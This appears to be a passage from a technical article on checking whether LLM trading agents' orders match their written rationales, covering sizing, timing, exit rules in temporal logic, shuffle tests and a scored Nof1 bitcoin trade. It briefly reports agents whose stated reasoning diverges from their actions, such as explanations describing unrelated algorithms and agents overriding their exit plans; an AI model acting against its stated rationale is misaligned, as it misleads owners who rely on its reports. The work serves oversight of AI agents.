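We can run the same test against volatility, where the correlation should be negative. The two tests can interfere with each other if, for example, an agent is more confident about volatile coins. Suppose size has a correlation of 0.10 with confidence and −0.50 with volatility, and confidence has a correlation of 0.50 with volatility. The partial correlation, which removes the effect of volatility, is:

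(0.10 − (−0.50 × 0.50)) / √((1 − 0.50²)(1 − 0.50²)) = 0.35 / 0.75 ≈ 0.47

The agent does trade larger when it is more confident, but its caution about volatile coins almost hid this.

We should test whether order size rises with confidence separately for each agent. If one agent always reports 0.9 confidence and stakes 20%, while another always reports 0.6 and stakes 5%, the pooled data will show a strong correlation even though neither agent adjusts its size. This is a risk in fleets like the one on Hyperliquid, where differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variance in leverage. Each step up on the owner's risk slider also added about 0.4 to leverage, so some of an agent's risk appetite may come from its settings rather than its rationale.

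The World Cup experiment shows why comparing bet size with confidence alone can mislead. The ordinary correlation between stake and confidence was 0.85 for Grok, 0.54 for Gemini, 0.53 for ChatGPT and −0.20 for Claude. Claude was betting more on unlikely results that it thought the market had underpriced, as Kelly betting can require. The Kelly formula gives a stake of zero when the belief and the price are both 0.80, but about 14% of the account when the belief is 0.40 and the price is 0.30. When we know the price, we should therefore check whether stakes rise with the Kelly fraction as well as with confidence.

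A low correlation may also mean that the confidence score is poor. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet fictional coins on their answers. Answers backed by at least 40,000 coins were about 99% accurate, while those with tiny bets were much less reliable. The size of a bet can therefore indicate how likely a model is to be right, and a stated confidence score might miss some of that information.

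An agent that always buys the same amount will fail the rank test, but it is inconsistent only if it said it would size its trades by confidence. We also need to allow for randomness. Over ten rounds of the *Wall Street Journal* game, Grok's bet on shares after reading one front page ranged from 10 to 25 times its wealth.

### Caps, lots and partial fills

An order can also be the wrong size for reasons unrelated to the thesis, so a tester should apply the limits the agent faced to the predicted size before recording a mismatch.

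The formula implied a stake of $1,812 from a $10,000 account for Raven-Agent's oil bet. If the exchange software capped each position at 15% of the account, the agent could stake at most $1,500, which buys 4,335 contracts at $0.346. If sellers were offering only 3,000 contracts at that price, the agent could spend only $1,038. An order for 4,335 contracts that filled 3,000 would therefore be consistent with the rationale, even though the position would be 43% smaller than the formula implied. An order for 500 contracts would be inconsistent with it, because neither the cap nor the limited supply explains an order that small.

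The real Raven-Agent limits the size of each trade, the money at stake on any one event, and its total exposure. It also reduces stakes when a market has little liquidity. Its orders either fill completely or not at all, so a missing position may mean the agent placed an order that didn't fill.

Lot sizes matter most for small accounts. If an agent wants $5,000 of a $32 share, it needs about 156 shares. If the market trades only in lots of 100, the agent can buy 100 shares for $3,200, which is 36% below its target, or 200 for $6,400, which is 28% above. A tester should accept either order, unless the agent has said $5,000 is its maximum.

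The trading instructions can also shrink an order. In *From Knowing to Doing*, agents must keep 1% to 3% of their money in cash when they open positions, and must not buy more of a stock that is already near its target weight. So an agent that writes "I will invest everything" and invests 98% is following its instructions.

Caps also weaken the rank test. If an agent wants to stake 16%, 20% and 30% on three trades but has a 15% cap, all three orders will be the same size, and the log won't show how the agent ranked them. It is better to use the sizes the model proposed before the software changed them. If the log contains only the final orders, the tester should give tied orders their average rank, calculate the ordinary correlation between the ranks, and report how many orders were at the cap.

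## When should the agent enter, and how long should it hold?

An agent can buy the right shares in the right quantity and still contradict its thesis by buying at the wrong time. Suppose it writes on Monday, "The company will beat its forecast on Thursday evening, and the shares will jump." To profit from the jump, it has to buy before the market closes on Thursday. Buying on Friday morning doesn't fit the thesis, even if the shares keep rising.

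### Entry windows and urgency

A dated event gives the agent a window in which to enter. In this example the window opens when the agent writes the text and closes when the market does on Thursday, so buying on Wednesday fits the thesis as well as buying on Monday. If the agent had written "I will buy after the results, once the uncertainty has gone", the window would open on Thursday evening.

An agent that thinks the market has not yet priced in some news should trade soon, because its advantage shrinks as other traders react. Suppose it expects a share to rise 2% over the next hour, or about 0.033% a minute. It can buy immediately by "crossing the spread", which means paying the lowest price any seller is asking. Or it can post a limit order at the highest price other buyers are offering, and wait. If those two prices are 0.05% apart, waiting saves at most 0.05%, and the expected rise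 cancels that saving in a minute and a half. A market order in the next decision cycle therefore fits the thesis, while a limit order well below the current price does not.

A valuation claim lets the agent wait, because "this share is worth $60 and costs $50" can stay true for months. A limit order at $49 fits the claim, even if it goes unfilled for a week, but so does a market order at $50, because most of the expected gain is still available. The claim rules out little besides buying at $61, so an urgent thesis tests the agent's timing much more strictly than a valuation thesis does.

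How strongly a match between an agent's thesis and its orders counts as evidence also depends on how the model usually trades. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) ran simulated markets with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, where economic theory predicted a price of $2 and six trades a round. Gemini 3.1 Pro agents crossed spreads of about $0.50 on average. GPT-5.4 agents mostly improved their offers a cent at a time until the spread had almost closed, and often ran out of time, averaging 2.2 to 3.8 trades a round. If an agent writes "act now" and crosses a wide spread, the match is therefore stronger evidence from GPT-5.4, which rarely crosses wide spreads, than from Gemini.

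When Gemini crossed the spread, its reasoning also used words like "immediate" and "guarantee" more often, and words like "strategic" and "maximize" less often. But Struski and colleagues picked these words because they differed most between the two kinds of decision, so some of the shift came from how the words were chosen. A tester should choose the urgency words using one set of trades and check them on another.

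### Splitting a large order

A large order can push the price against the trader, so traders often split it into smaller ones. The simplest schedule trades equal amounts at regular intervals, such as 200 shares a minute for 30 minutes to buy 6,000. An agent with an urgent thesis should trade more near the start.

A standard formula for front-loading gives the quantity left to trade at time *t*:

remaining = *Q* × sinh(κ(*T* − *t*)) / sinh(κ*T*)

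*Q* is the total quantity, *T* is the time allowed, and κ sets the urgency. When κ is close to zero, the agent trades at an even pace and has traded half the order halfway through the time allowed. When κ*T* is 2, it has traded about 68% by then. A tester can use this share as a measure of urgency and compare it with the agent's stated thesis.

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?*, used this formula as one of the baselines for a system in which language models split large orders. They tested it on 210 simulated orders with real prices from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange. The model first divided the time into five-minute slots, gave each a score from −1 to 1, and stated its overall confidence. Software then calculated each slot's share of the order:

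share of slot *n* = (1 − λ*c*) / *N* + λ*c* × exp(*aₙ*) / Σ exp(*aⱼ*)

Here *N* is the number of slots, *aₙ* is the slot's score, *c* is the confidence (from 0 to 1), and λ limits the model's influence. The study set λ to 0.3. Suppose a model has to sell 6,000 shares in six slots, predicts that the price will fall, and scores the slots 1, 0.5, 0, 0, −0.5 and −1 with a confidence of 0.8. The software would sell about 1,293 shares in the first slot and 832 in the last, compared with 1,000 each in an even schedule. The orders show only a mild preference for selling early, even though the model gave the first slot the highest possible score and the last slot the lowest. The test should therefore use the scores if the log contains them.

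An agent can also trade early out of habit. A second step in the system adjusted the quantity each minute, and the models tended to trade more near the start of each slot than the end. The average adjustment, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell by roughly 0.1 to 0.16 over a slot. A slightly front-loaded schedule is therefore weak evidence of an urgent thesis, and the tester should compare it with the agent's usual schedule.

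In this experiment, DeepSeek-v4-flash, the better of the two models, got worse prices when it waited. Its prices were 0.0226% worse than the average market price with orders that crossed the spread, and 0.0392% worse with limit orders that waited, partly because the system had to trade the unfilled remainder at the market price in the final minute. But an agent that wrote "I will wait for a better price" and did so was consistent, even if waiting cost it money.

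### How long the position should last

A holding period is easiest to test when the agent states a horizon or an event date. For example, an agent that writes "sell after Thursday's earnings" should sell soon after the report.

If the agent gives only a profit target and a stop-loss, we can estimate how long the price will take to reach one of them. Suppose the price follows a random walk with no upward or downward drift and a daily volatility of *s*. If the target is *a* above the entry price and the stop is *b* below it, then:

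expected time to exit = *ab* / *s*²

Baviera, in *Transaction costs*, derives the average exit time for this kind of price, with and without drift. Without drift, a target 3% above the entry price, a stop 2% below it and a volatility of 2% a day give an average exit time of 3 × 2 / 2² = 1.5 days.

The gambler's ruin formula in *Strategic Queues with Priority Classes* (2025) implies that the price reaches the stop first with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*), which is 60% here, and the target first with probability 40%. The average squared move at the exit is therefore 0.4 × 3² + 0.6 × 2² = 6. A random walk's average squared move grows by *s*² = 4 a day, so the average time to exit is 6 / 4 = 1.5 days.

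Individual holding times vary a lot around this average. The formulas in *A random walk proof of the Christoffel-Darboux formula* (2015) give a standard deviation of about 1.3 days. About 19% of such trades would end within half a day and 45% within one day, while 11% would still be open after three days. One exit after half a day is therefore weak evidence that the agent abandoned its plan.

The exit price is much better evidence than the holding time. If the price had reached the target or the stop, the exit fits the plan, however early it came. If the agent sold when the price was up 0.5%, the exit contradicts the plan, even if the agent had held for exactly 1.5 days.

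The formula is more useful for checking whether the parts of a rationale are consistent. If the agent wrote that it would hold for three weeks (15 trading days) with the same target and stop, the trade would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting that long. A target of 10% and a stop of 6% would be much more consistent with that holding period, since the formula then gives 10 × 6 / 2² = 15 days.

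We can also use it to test many trades at once. Over 25 independent trades with these levels, the average holding time should fall between about 1 and 2 days 95% of the time, so an average of 0.6 days would suggest the agent was closing trades early. For trades with different levels, we can divide each holding time by its expected value before averaging. Real prices have jumps and quiet periods, so the true range is probably wider.

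A bullish thesis predicts an upward drift, but the drift may change the expected time very little. If the price drifts up by 1% a day in our example, the expected time falls only from 1.5 to 1.44 days, although the chance of reaching the target first rises from 40% to 69%.

In Nof1's bitcoin trade, the target was about 2.75% above the purchase price and the stop about 1.54% below. If we assume a volatility of 2.5% a day, the expected time to reach either one is about 16 hours. The trade lasted 15 hours and 44 minutes, but such times vary so much that the close match is mostly luck.

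### Writing the exit plan as a rule

To check an exit plan automatically, the tester has to turn it into a rule about what must happen and when. The bitcoin agent's plan to exit the trade if the 4-hour RSI fell below 40 could become "sell within one cycle once the 4-hour RSI closes below 40". The tester also has to specify how to calculate the RSI, how long a cycle lasts, and whether "sell" means the whole position.

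Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules like this. Engineers use it to specify how physical systems such as cars and robots should behave. It combines comparisons, such as "RSI < 40", with operators for time, including "always" (G) and "eventually" (F). The exit rule becomes:

G( RSI < 40 → F≤1 (holding = 0) )

Whenever the RSI is below 40 at the latest four-hour close, the agent's holding must be zero at some point within one cycle.

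Small differences in wording can change the rule. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a value that is below a threshold from one that crosses it. Suppose the agent buys when the RSI is already 38. A rule to sell whenever the RSI *is* below 40 requires it to sell at once, but a rule to sell when the RSI *falls* below 40 doesn't apply until the RSI has risen above 40 and dropped again.

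Signal temporal logic can also measure how narrowly an agent kept a rule, using a score called robustness. A positive score means the agent kept the rule, a negative score means it broke the rule, and the size shows by how much (*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, 2026). *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) defines the score for a simple comparison as the distance from the threshold. For "always" it is the lowest score over the period, and for "eventually" the highest. If an agent promises never to exceed 10× leverage and uses 6×, 9× and 9.5×, the scores are 4, 1 and 0.5, so its overall score is 0.5. If it had also used 12×, the overall score would be −2.

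A rule that never triggered also gets a positive score. For example, if the RSI never closed below 41.2, the exit rule scores at least 1.2. Testers should therefore report how often each rule triggered. They should also be careful with rules that mix units, because the exit rule's score could otherwise depend on comparing RSI points with bitcoins.

*Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023) describes time robustness, which measures how far events could shift in time before the judgment of whether a rule was kept would change. If the agent's rule is to sell within one three-minute cycle after the RSI closes below 40, and it sells after two minutes, its margin is one minute.

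### Translating English into temporal logic

Language models can translate English into temporal logic, but they have made many mistakes. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs*, had a fine-tuned model draft each formula and GPT-4 revise it using similar examples. Human judges accepted 62.4% of the results, compared with 53.0% for GPT-4 alone.

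One of GPT-4's errors would be serious in a trading test. The English rule required a response within a set time whenever a signal crossed a threshold, but GPT-4's formula counted that time from the start of the whole period. With the same mistake, our exit rule would require the agent to sell within one cycle of *opening* the trade if the RSI ever closes below 40, so an agent that sold on time three days after opening would fail.

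Ye and colleagues trained a small model to work through each translation in steps and use tools for the arithmetic. They compared it with larger models on rules from engineering:

| System | Automatic match, English | Human check, English | Hand-written rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% | 51% |

The automatic match compares each formula's structure with a reference answer, so it can reject a correct formula written differently. This probably explains much of the gap between Claude's first two scores. But even the human judges rejected nearly half of the formulas.

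Asking a model to translate a rule several times doesn't solve the problem. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 mistranslated 48% of rules, even with 20 examples in its prompt. When all five of its attempts at a rule agreed, the translation was still wrong 37.5% of the time. Some of the English was ambiguous, since 114 of the benchmark's instructions had conflicting reference answers.

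A filter rejected doubtful translations, partly by translating each formula back into English and comparing it with the original. With accepted errors limited to 10% of all rules, the filter accepted 34.7% of the rules. Because that 10% is a share of all rules, including rejected ones, up to 29% of the accepted translations could still be wrong (0.10 / 0.347).

Specialized models can do far better on familiar material. In the same study, a model fine-tuned for the task had an error rate of about 2%. But *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) warns that near-perfect scores on older benchmarks measure only the logic, not whether a system connects each term to the right thing in a new setting. A formula could have perfect logic but use the one-hour RSI instead of the four-hour one.

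Trading rules may be easier than these benchmarks suggest. The formulas in Fang and colleagues' dataset contain 20 operators on average, while our exit rule needs only a few. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that success fell as rules became longer and more deeply nested. Newer models probably also make fewer mistakes. Still, it is safer to write a few rule templates by hand and have the model fill in only the blanks, such as the indicator, the threshold and the deadline. Most models did well at a similar task in the MintEval experiment, where they chose trading rules from a menu.

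### When the agent changes its plan

Agents should sometimes change their plans, but if every change is accepted, no order can violate a plan. A reasonable standard is to accept a change only if the agent logged it before the order and cited new information.

Suppose an agent plans to hold a share until Thursday. On Tuesday at 9:05 the company cuts its forecast, at 9:07 the agent writes "the forecast cut removes my reason to hold", and at 9:08 it sells. The tester should accept this amendment and judge the sale against the new plan. If the agent wrote the same sentence at 9:10, after selling, the tester should judge the sale against the original plan.

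"Something new" means information that the agent did not have when it wrote the plan and that the plan did not already cover. If the agent set a stop-loss 5% below its purchase price, the plan already allowed for a 2% fall, so that fall is not a reason to sell. A 4.9% fall is also not a reason to move the stop further away. The tester should check that the new information appeared in the agent's prompt or tool results, since a model could invent it.

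Shen and colleagues tried making their model automatically write a new plan after each five-minute slot. This gave worse prices for orders lasting 10 to 40 minutes, but better ones for orders lasting 50 to 60 minutes, so frequent changes are not always a sign of poor planning. But each plan predicts only the orders sent while it is in force, so an agent that replans every five minutes can follow every plan and still abandon a thesis about next month. We should therefore also compare its orders with the original plan and report how many amendments it made.

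### Positions still open when the data end

Some positions will still be open when the data end. Statisticians call their holding periods censored, because we know only how long each had lasted by then, not its full length.

Leaving out positions that are still open makes the agent seem to sell sooner than it does. Suppose an agent held six positions for a total of 9 days before closing them, and has held four others for a total of 12 days so far. The closed positions lasted 1.5 days on average. If an exit is equally likely on any day, a better estimate of the average holding time is the total time divided by the number of exits, or 21 / 6 = 3.5 days. A survival curve, which recalculates the share of positions still open after each exit, doesn't need that assumption.

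For rules, Deshmukh and colleagues calculate the highest and lowest robustness scores that the missing data could produce. If both are positive, the agent has kept the rule whatever happens next, and if both are negative, it has already broken the rule. Otherwise the result is undecided, as when the rule is to sell by Friday and the data end on Wednesday with the position still open.

Positions that are still open when the data end can badly distort the results if their promised holding period isn't over. Suppose an agent opens ten positions, promises to hold each for 20 days, and sells two of them early. If the data end after 10 days, the other eight are undecided. Dropping them gives a failure rate of 100%, and counting them as successes gives 20%. The simplest solution is to include only positions opened early enough for the data to cover the full holding period. With 60 days of data and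 a 20-day promise, these are the positions opened in the first 40 days.

If the operator closes every position at the end of a competition, the tester should treat those positions as censored too, because the agent did not choose to sell.

### Cancelled orders

An agent's positions may fit its thesis even when many of its canceled orders don't. Suppose an agent holds 50 shares and writes that the price will rise. Over the next hour, it posts 20 offers to sell 500 shares each and cancels every one within seconds, while its small purchases go through. Its position looks bullish, but if any one of the offers had filled, the agent would have been up to 450 shares short. The tester should calculate the exposure each order would have created if filled, and record how long the order lasted.

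Many unfilled or cancelled orders don't contradict the agent's thesis. A trade with a profit target and a stop-loss has two exit orders, and when one fills, the software should cancel the other. A bullish agent will therefore cancel a sell order every time it completes such a trade, but that order would only have closed its position.

An agent may also cancel an order to replace it with a better one. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the system cancelled its unfilled limit orders in the final minute and traded the remaining quantity at the market price. The new orders were on the same side as the old ones, so they fit the original instruction.

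A low fill rate may come from a model's bargaining style. In Struski and colleagues' markets, sellers using GPT-5.4 mini submitted about three times as many orders as buyers, mostly to improve the price by a cent, so a much smaller share of their orders filled.

A high cancellation rate is therefore suspicious only when the cancelled orders oppose the thesis, are too large to be exits from the current position, and disappear repeatedly without a replacement on the same side. It also helps to compare them with the agent's other orders at similar distances from the market price. If the agent cancels 95% of its large sell orders but only 30% of its buy orders, a general habit of cancelling can't explain the difference. A software bug still could, so the pattern contradicts the thesis but doesn't prove the intent that spoofing requires.

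## How are the separate checks combined into one score?

Suppose an agent gets the direction, instrument and timing right but buys twice as much as its thesis implies. It passes three checks out of four, but some checks are much easier to pass than others. An agent that nearly always buys will usually match a bullish thesis on direction, even if it ignores what it wrote.

A likelihood ratio allows for this. For each feature of the order, we take the probability of what the agent did if it was following its rationale, and divide it by the probability under the baseline, which here means the agent's usual habits. Then we take the logarithm:

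score = log₂( P(feature | rationale) / P(feature | baseline) )

The score is measured in bits. A score of 1 means the agent's choice was twice as likely if it followed its rationale as if it didn't, and −1 means it was half as likely. If the rationale doesn't mention a feature, the two probabilities are equal and the score is zero.

Statisticians use the same method to decide whether two records describe the same person. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) describes an early case from 1959, in which researchers linked 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records without a shared identity number. Their program found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were wrong. In later versions of the method, agreement on a rare name counts for more than agreement on a common one, so two records for "Xander" are more likely to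 match than two for "John". Similarly, if an agent usually buys, a short sale that fits its thesis counts for more than a purchase that does.

### What a match on direction is worth

Barton and colleagues studied a Hyperliquid fleet in which about 78% of entries were long. If an agent with this habit writes that a price will rise and then buys, the match scores at most log₂(1 / 0.78) = 0.36 bits. If it writes that the price will fall and sells short, the match scores up to log₂(1 / 0.22) = 2.2 bits, about six times as much. In *AgenticAITA* (2026), a trading system made of several language-model agents, 90.4% of signals were long, so a long that matched its thesis would score at most 0.15 bits.

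These are upper limits because they assume that an agent following its rationale never slips. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) gives a more realistic range. Language models wrote plans for their bids in several kinds of auction, and the direction in the plan (below, at or above what the item was worth to the bidder) agreed with the actual bid in 83% to 98% of plans. If trading agents are similar, the scores with a 78% long baseline would be:

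| Rationale | Order | Score at 98% agreement | Score at 83% agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | Long | +0.33 | +0.09 |
| Short | Short | +2.16 | +1.92 |
| Long | Short | −3.46 | −0.37 |
| Short | Long | −5.29 | −2.20 |

When an agent's orders match its stated direction only 83% of the time, writing "long" and then going short lowers its score very little. The other 17% of orders go against the thesis anyway, and that is not far below the agent's usual 22% share of shorts.

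Extraction errors also reduce the value of a match. Suppose an agent never contradicts itself, but a parser misreads the direction of a quarter of its rationales. Many of the rationales it labels "short" are really bullish, so the agent goes short after only 46% of them. A matched short is then worth log₂(0.46 / 0.22) ≈ 1.1 bits, about half its value with a perfect parser.

### Adding up the features

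If the features are independent, we can add their scores. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the statistics behind a record-matching program, gives an example that compares two records. The score starts at −6.67 bits, because two records picked at random rarely belong to the same person. The guide then adds or subtracts bits for forename, surname, date of birth, city and email address. The total is 9.48 bits, or a probability of about 99.9% that the records match.

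In a trading example with invented figures, the agent writes in the morning, "Ethereum is going up, so I will put 5% of the account into it before noon."

| Feature | Chance if it follows the text | Chance from habit | Match | Mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goes long | 98% | 78% | +0.33 | −3.46 |
| Chooses ethereum | 98% | 25% | +1.97 | −5.23 |
| Orders 4.5–5.5% of the account | 90% | 12% | +2.91 | −3.14 |
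| Orders before noon | 95% | 50% | +0.93 | −3.32 |

Four matches add up to 6.1 bits, which means an agent that follows its text is about 70 times as likely to place the order as one that follows its habits. If every feature matches except size, the total is only 0.1 bits. A rationale too vague to test would also score about zero, so a tester should publish the score for each feature as well as the total.

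Features of an order are often not independent, so adding their separate scores can give the wrong total. Suppose an agent uses 20× leverage on 10% of its trades, stakes more than a third of its cash on 10%, and does both on 8%. If it announces both and does both, adding the separate scores gives 3.3 + 3.3 = 6.6 bits, but the correct score is log₂(1 / 0.08) = 3.6 bits. One way to get the correct score is to score each feature given the ones already scored. When the agent uses 20× leverage, the chance of a large stake is 80%, so the stake adds only 0.3 bits.

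With many features, we would need a very long order history to estimate those probabilities. Logistic regression needs less data because it learns one weight per feature. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) uses it to combine several measures of whether two texts have the same author, with weights learned from pairs whose authors are known. A trading tester could learn the weights from an agent's real pairs of rationales and orders, and from false pairs that match rationales with the wrong orders. Two features that nearly duplicate each other would split the weight that one would get alone. The tester should learn the weights from days before the ones being tested.

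Dependence between features matters more when the features are weak evidence. Binette and Steorts describe a 2019 study by Xu and colleagues in which a model that allowed for dependence matched records more accurately when the fields were poor at telling people apart, but made little difference when they were good at it. An order's direction is weak evidence for an agent that nearly always buys, so a score that relies on direction and other weak features probably needs to correct for dependence.

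### The shuffle test

The baseline probabilities are estimates and can be wrong, but the shuffle test doesn't need them. We pair each rationale with an order that the same agent sent at another time, calculate the match rate, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times with different pairings. If the agent's orders follow its rationales, the real match rate should be well above the shuffled ones.

Suppose 78% of an agent's rationales and 78% of its orders are long, and the two agree 95% of the time. Shuffling the rationales among the orders would still give agreement about 0.78² + 0.22² = 66% of the time, so the real pairing adds 29 percentage points. If 90.4% of both were long, the shuffled match rate would be 83%, so the agent could write its rationales at random in that proportion and still appear to follow them most of the time.

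The test has little power when an agent rarely varies its orders. If an agent sends ten orders, one of them short, and all ten match the predictions, one shuffle in ten will also give a perfect score, so even a perfect score isn't significant at the usual 5% level. With two shorts, the figure is 1 in 45, or 2.2%. If all ten orders are long, every shuffle gives the same score as the original order, and the test can't detect anything.

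We should run the shuffle test separately for each agent, as with the rank test for size. Suppose one agent is always bullish and always buys, and another is always bearish and always sells short. Shuffling their orders together cuts the match rate from 100% to about 50%, even though neither agent's text helps us tell one of its own orders from another.

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) used a similar control in *Decodable but Not Faithful*. They trained a small classifier to tell from a model's internal representation of a rationale whether a mathematical proof was valid. It was right 100% of the time, but only 41% of the time when they trained it on random labels. Guessing would give about 50%. Their experiments also show why a tester should run the shuffle test on more than the labelled fields. In a programming task, another model made correct structured claims, but its written explanations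 described unrelated algorithms. A trading agent's "direction" field could likewise match its orders while its prose discussed a different coin.

Another problem is that prices can affect both the text and the order. If an agent writes bullish text and buys after every rise, the real pairs will match better than the shuffled ones, even if the text adds nothing to what we could guess from the price. *A test for partial correlation between repeatedly observed nonstationary nonlinear timeseries* (Harris, 2021) gives a way to remove the effect of a common cause like this. It tests whether, after the effect of a third series is removed, one series predicts another from the same session better than it predicts one from a different session. In trading, the sessions could be days, and the three series could be the rationales, the orders and the market price.

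The tester has to remove the market's effect for both days being compared. In Harris's simulation, removing it for only one session produced a significant negative correlation where none existed. It is simpler to swap orders only between days when prices moved similarly.

### Why the trading day is the unit

The same news and prices affect all 20 orders an agent sends on a Tuesday, so the orders aren't 20 independent pieces of evidence. Barton and colleagues found that confidence intervals calculated from individual positions were about 2.5 times too narrow, so they treat the market day as the unit of analysis.

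An interval that should be 2.5 times wider corresponds to a sample about 6 times smaller, so the 6,400 closed positions in the main analysis would be worth about 1,000 independent ones. The positions came from 47 days, or about 136 a day. With that many positions per day, a correlation of only 0.04 between positions on the same day is enough to make the interval 2.5 times wider.

Suppose an agent sends 20 orders a day for ten days. On nine days every order matches its rationale, and on the tenth the agent misreads one headline and every order contradicts it. The match rate is 90%. If we treat the 200 orders as independent, the 95% interval is about 4 percentage points either way. If we calculate a match rate for each day and treat the ten days as independent, it is about 23 points either way. The second interval is the right one to use, since we have seen only one bad day and don't know how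 often such days happen.

The shuffle test should also swap whole days of orders rather than single ones. Otherwise a morning rationale could be paired with an afternoon order from the same trade, and the two would probably still match. If an agent holds one view for three weeks, its orders on Monday and Tuesday are not independent either, so the tester should use blocks longer than a day.

Comparisons between agents need the same care, because the agents may not have traded on the same days. Barton and colleagues withdrew two claims that a particular group of agents was the only profitable one, after checking which dates each group's results came from. They also found a spread of about $3,500 in the results of agents with identical prompts. A tester could run two copies of one agent and ignore any score difference between other agents that is smaller than the gap between the copies.

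### Scoring a real trade

Nof1 published enough detail about Claude Sonnet 4.5's bitcoin trade for us to try most of these checks. Nof1 did not score the trade, so the calculations here are ours. We use the price in the prompt, $107,982.50, because the agent had not seen the fill price when it wrote its rationale.

| Check | Expected from the text | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction and coin | Long bitcoin | Long bitcoin |
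| Quantity | 0.616 bitcoin | 0.62 bitcoin |
| Loss if the price hits the stop | $997 | $1,005 |
| Exit | $111,000, $106,361, or a four-hour RSI below 40 | $111,000 |
| Time to exit | 32 to 38 hours on average | 15 hours 44 minutes |

The reasoning trace proposes using 40% of the available cash at 20× leverage:

0.40 × $8,308.94 × 20 / $107,982.50 = 0.616 bitcoin

The agent ordered 0.62, the same number rounded to two decimal places. The stop was $1,621.50 below the price, so a loss at the stop would be 0.62 × $1,621.50 = $1,005, less than 1% above the loss the agent stated.

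The quantity and the loss are probably one match, because once the quantity matches, the loss almost has to match too. The stated risk of $997 is 30% of the $3,323 margin. At 20× leverage, that is the loss from a 1.5% fall in price, and the stop was 1.5% below the price. The agent seems to have chosen the margin, leverage and stop first and then calculated the risk from them.

With the Hyperliquid fleet's baseline, the entry's direction scores at most 0.36 bits. The true figure is probably lower, because Nof1 reports that Claude "rarely ever shorts". If Claude went short on 5% of its entries, a long that matched the prediction would score only 0.07 bits.

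The choice of bitcoin could add more to the score. The agents could trade six coins, but the rules did not let Claude add to the XRP it already held, which left five. If Claude was equally likely to pick any of them, choosing bitcoin adds 2.3 bits. We can't score the order's size without more of Claude's order history. If one in 20 of its earlier orders had been within 5% of 0.616 bitcoin, a match on size would add up to 4.3 bits. But most of these bits would only reward the agent for copying from its own trace.

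It is better to score the whole holding period once than to score each of the agent's 443 decisions to hold. If the agent normally holds 99% of the time, each hold scores 0.0145 bits, and 443 of them add up to 6.4. That total would overstate the evidence, because the prompts came about two minutes apart and contained almost the same data. The invalidation condition also doesn't seem to have been tested, since the four-hour RSI readings in the last prompt never fall below 45.4 after the entry. If Claude usually closed 30% of its trades before they reached the stop or the target, keeping this one open would score about 0.5 bits. The same behavior would score higher for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which overrode its exit plans more often in Nof1's trials.

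The exit time adds very little. The exit-time formula gives an average of about 16 hours at the 2.5% daily volatility assumed earlier, but the market appears calmer in the prompt's data. The average trading range over the previous 14 four-hour periods was $1,146, which for a random walk implies a daily volatility of about 1.6%. The last ten prices, three minutes apart, imply about 1.8%. With the target 2.79% above the price and the stop 1.50% below it, the formula gives an average of 38 hours at the lower volatility and 32 at the higher one. Between 29% and 35% of such trades would end within 15 hours and 44 minutes, as this one did, so its early exit is unremarkable.

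The agent's stated confidence of 0.72 is harder to interpret. If the price had no upward or downward drift, the chance of reaching the target before the stop would be:

1,621.50 / (1,621.50 + 3,017.50) ≈ 35%

If 0.72 means the probability of reaching the target first, the agent was claiming an edge that doubled its chances. For that to be true at the volatilities above, bitcoin would have to drift upwards by more than 1% a day.

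We can also put 0.72 into the Kelly formula. The trade would make $1.86 for each dollar lost at the stop, so full Kelly would risk (1.86 × 0.72 − 0.28) / 1.86 ≈ 57% of the account. The agent risked $997 out of $10,258.87, or 9.7%, about a sixth of full Kelly. That size is plausible for a cautious trader, especially one that already had money at risk in XRP, but we can't conclude much from it because the agent never stated a Kelly fraction.

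Several fields were ambiguous:

- Nof1 required a confidence score between 0 and 1, but its post doesn't define what the score is the probability of. Its prompt also tied position size to confidence, so 0.72 may be a measure of conviction rather than a forecast.
- The target was "toward $110,000" in the trace, "$110k-111k" in the justification and $111,000 in the order. With a target of $110,000, the chance of success without drift would be 45% rather than 35%.
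- The agent gave no horizon, so an exit after two weeks would have fit the text just as well.
- The invalidation condition doesn't specify whether the RSI has to be below 40 at the end of a four-hour period or only at some point during it.

The trade's profit should not add to its score, because a trade can profit by luck. A trader who picked the same stop and target at random would have won about a third of the time. Luck can also produce large profits over longer periods. *Zero alpha* (2025) tested a random strategy with similar leverage and trading frequency on the six coins. About 10% of the random runs did as well as the best model had by late October, when it had more than doubled its money.

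### Why most alarms are false

An owner with thousands of orders will want the program to flag the suspicious ones. If real mismatches are rare, most of the flags will be wrong even if the checker is good, as with the faulty parser earlier.

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 orders and 10 of them contradict its rationale. A checker catches 90% of real mismatches and wrongly flags 5% of the consistent orders. It will flag 9 real mismatches and about 50 consistent orders, so only 15% of the alarms are real. The result depends heavily on how common mismatches are:

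| True mismatch rate | Real alarms per 1,000 orders | False alarms per 1,000 orders | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 1% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |

We can do the same calculation in bits. With a mismatch rate of 1%, we start at log₂(0.01 / 0.99) = −6.6 bits, and an alarm adds log₂(0.90 / 0.05) = 4.2 bits. The total is −2.5 bits, which corresponds to a 15% probability of a mismatch.

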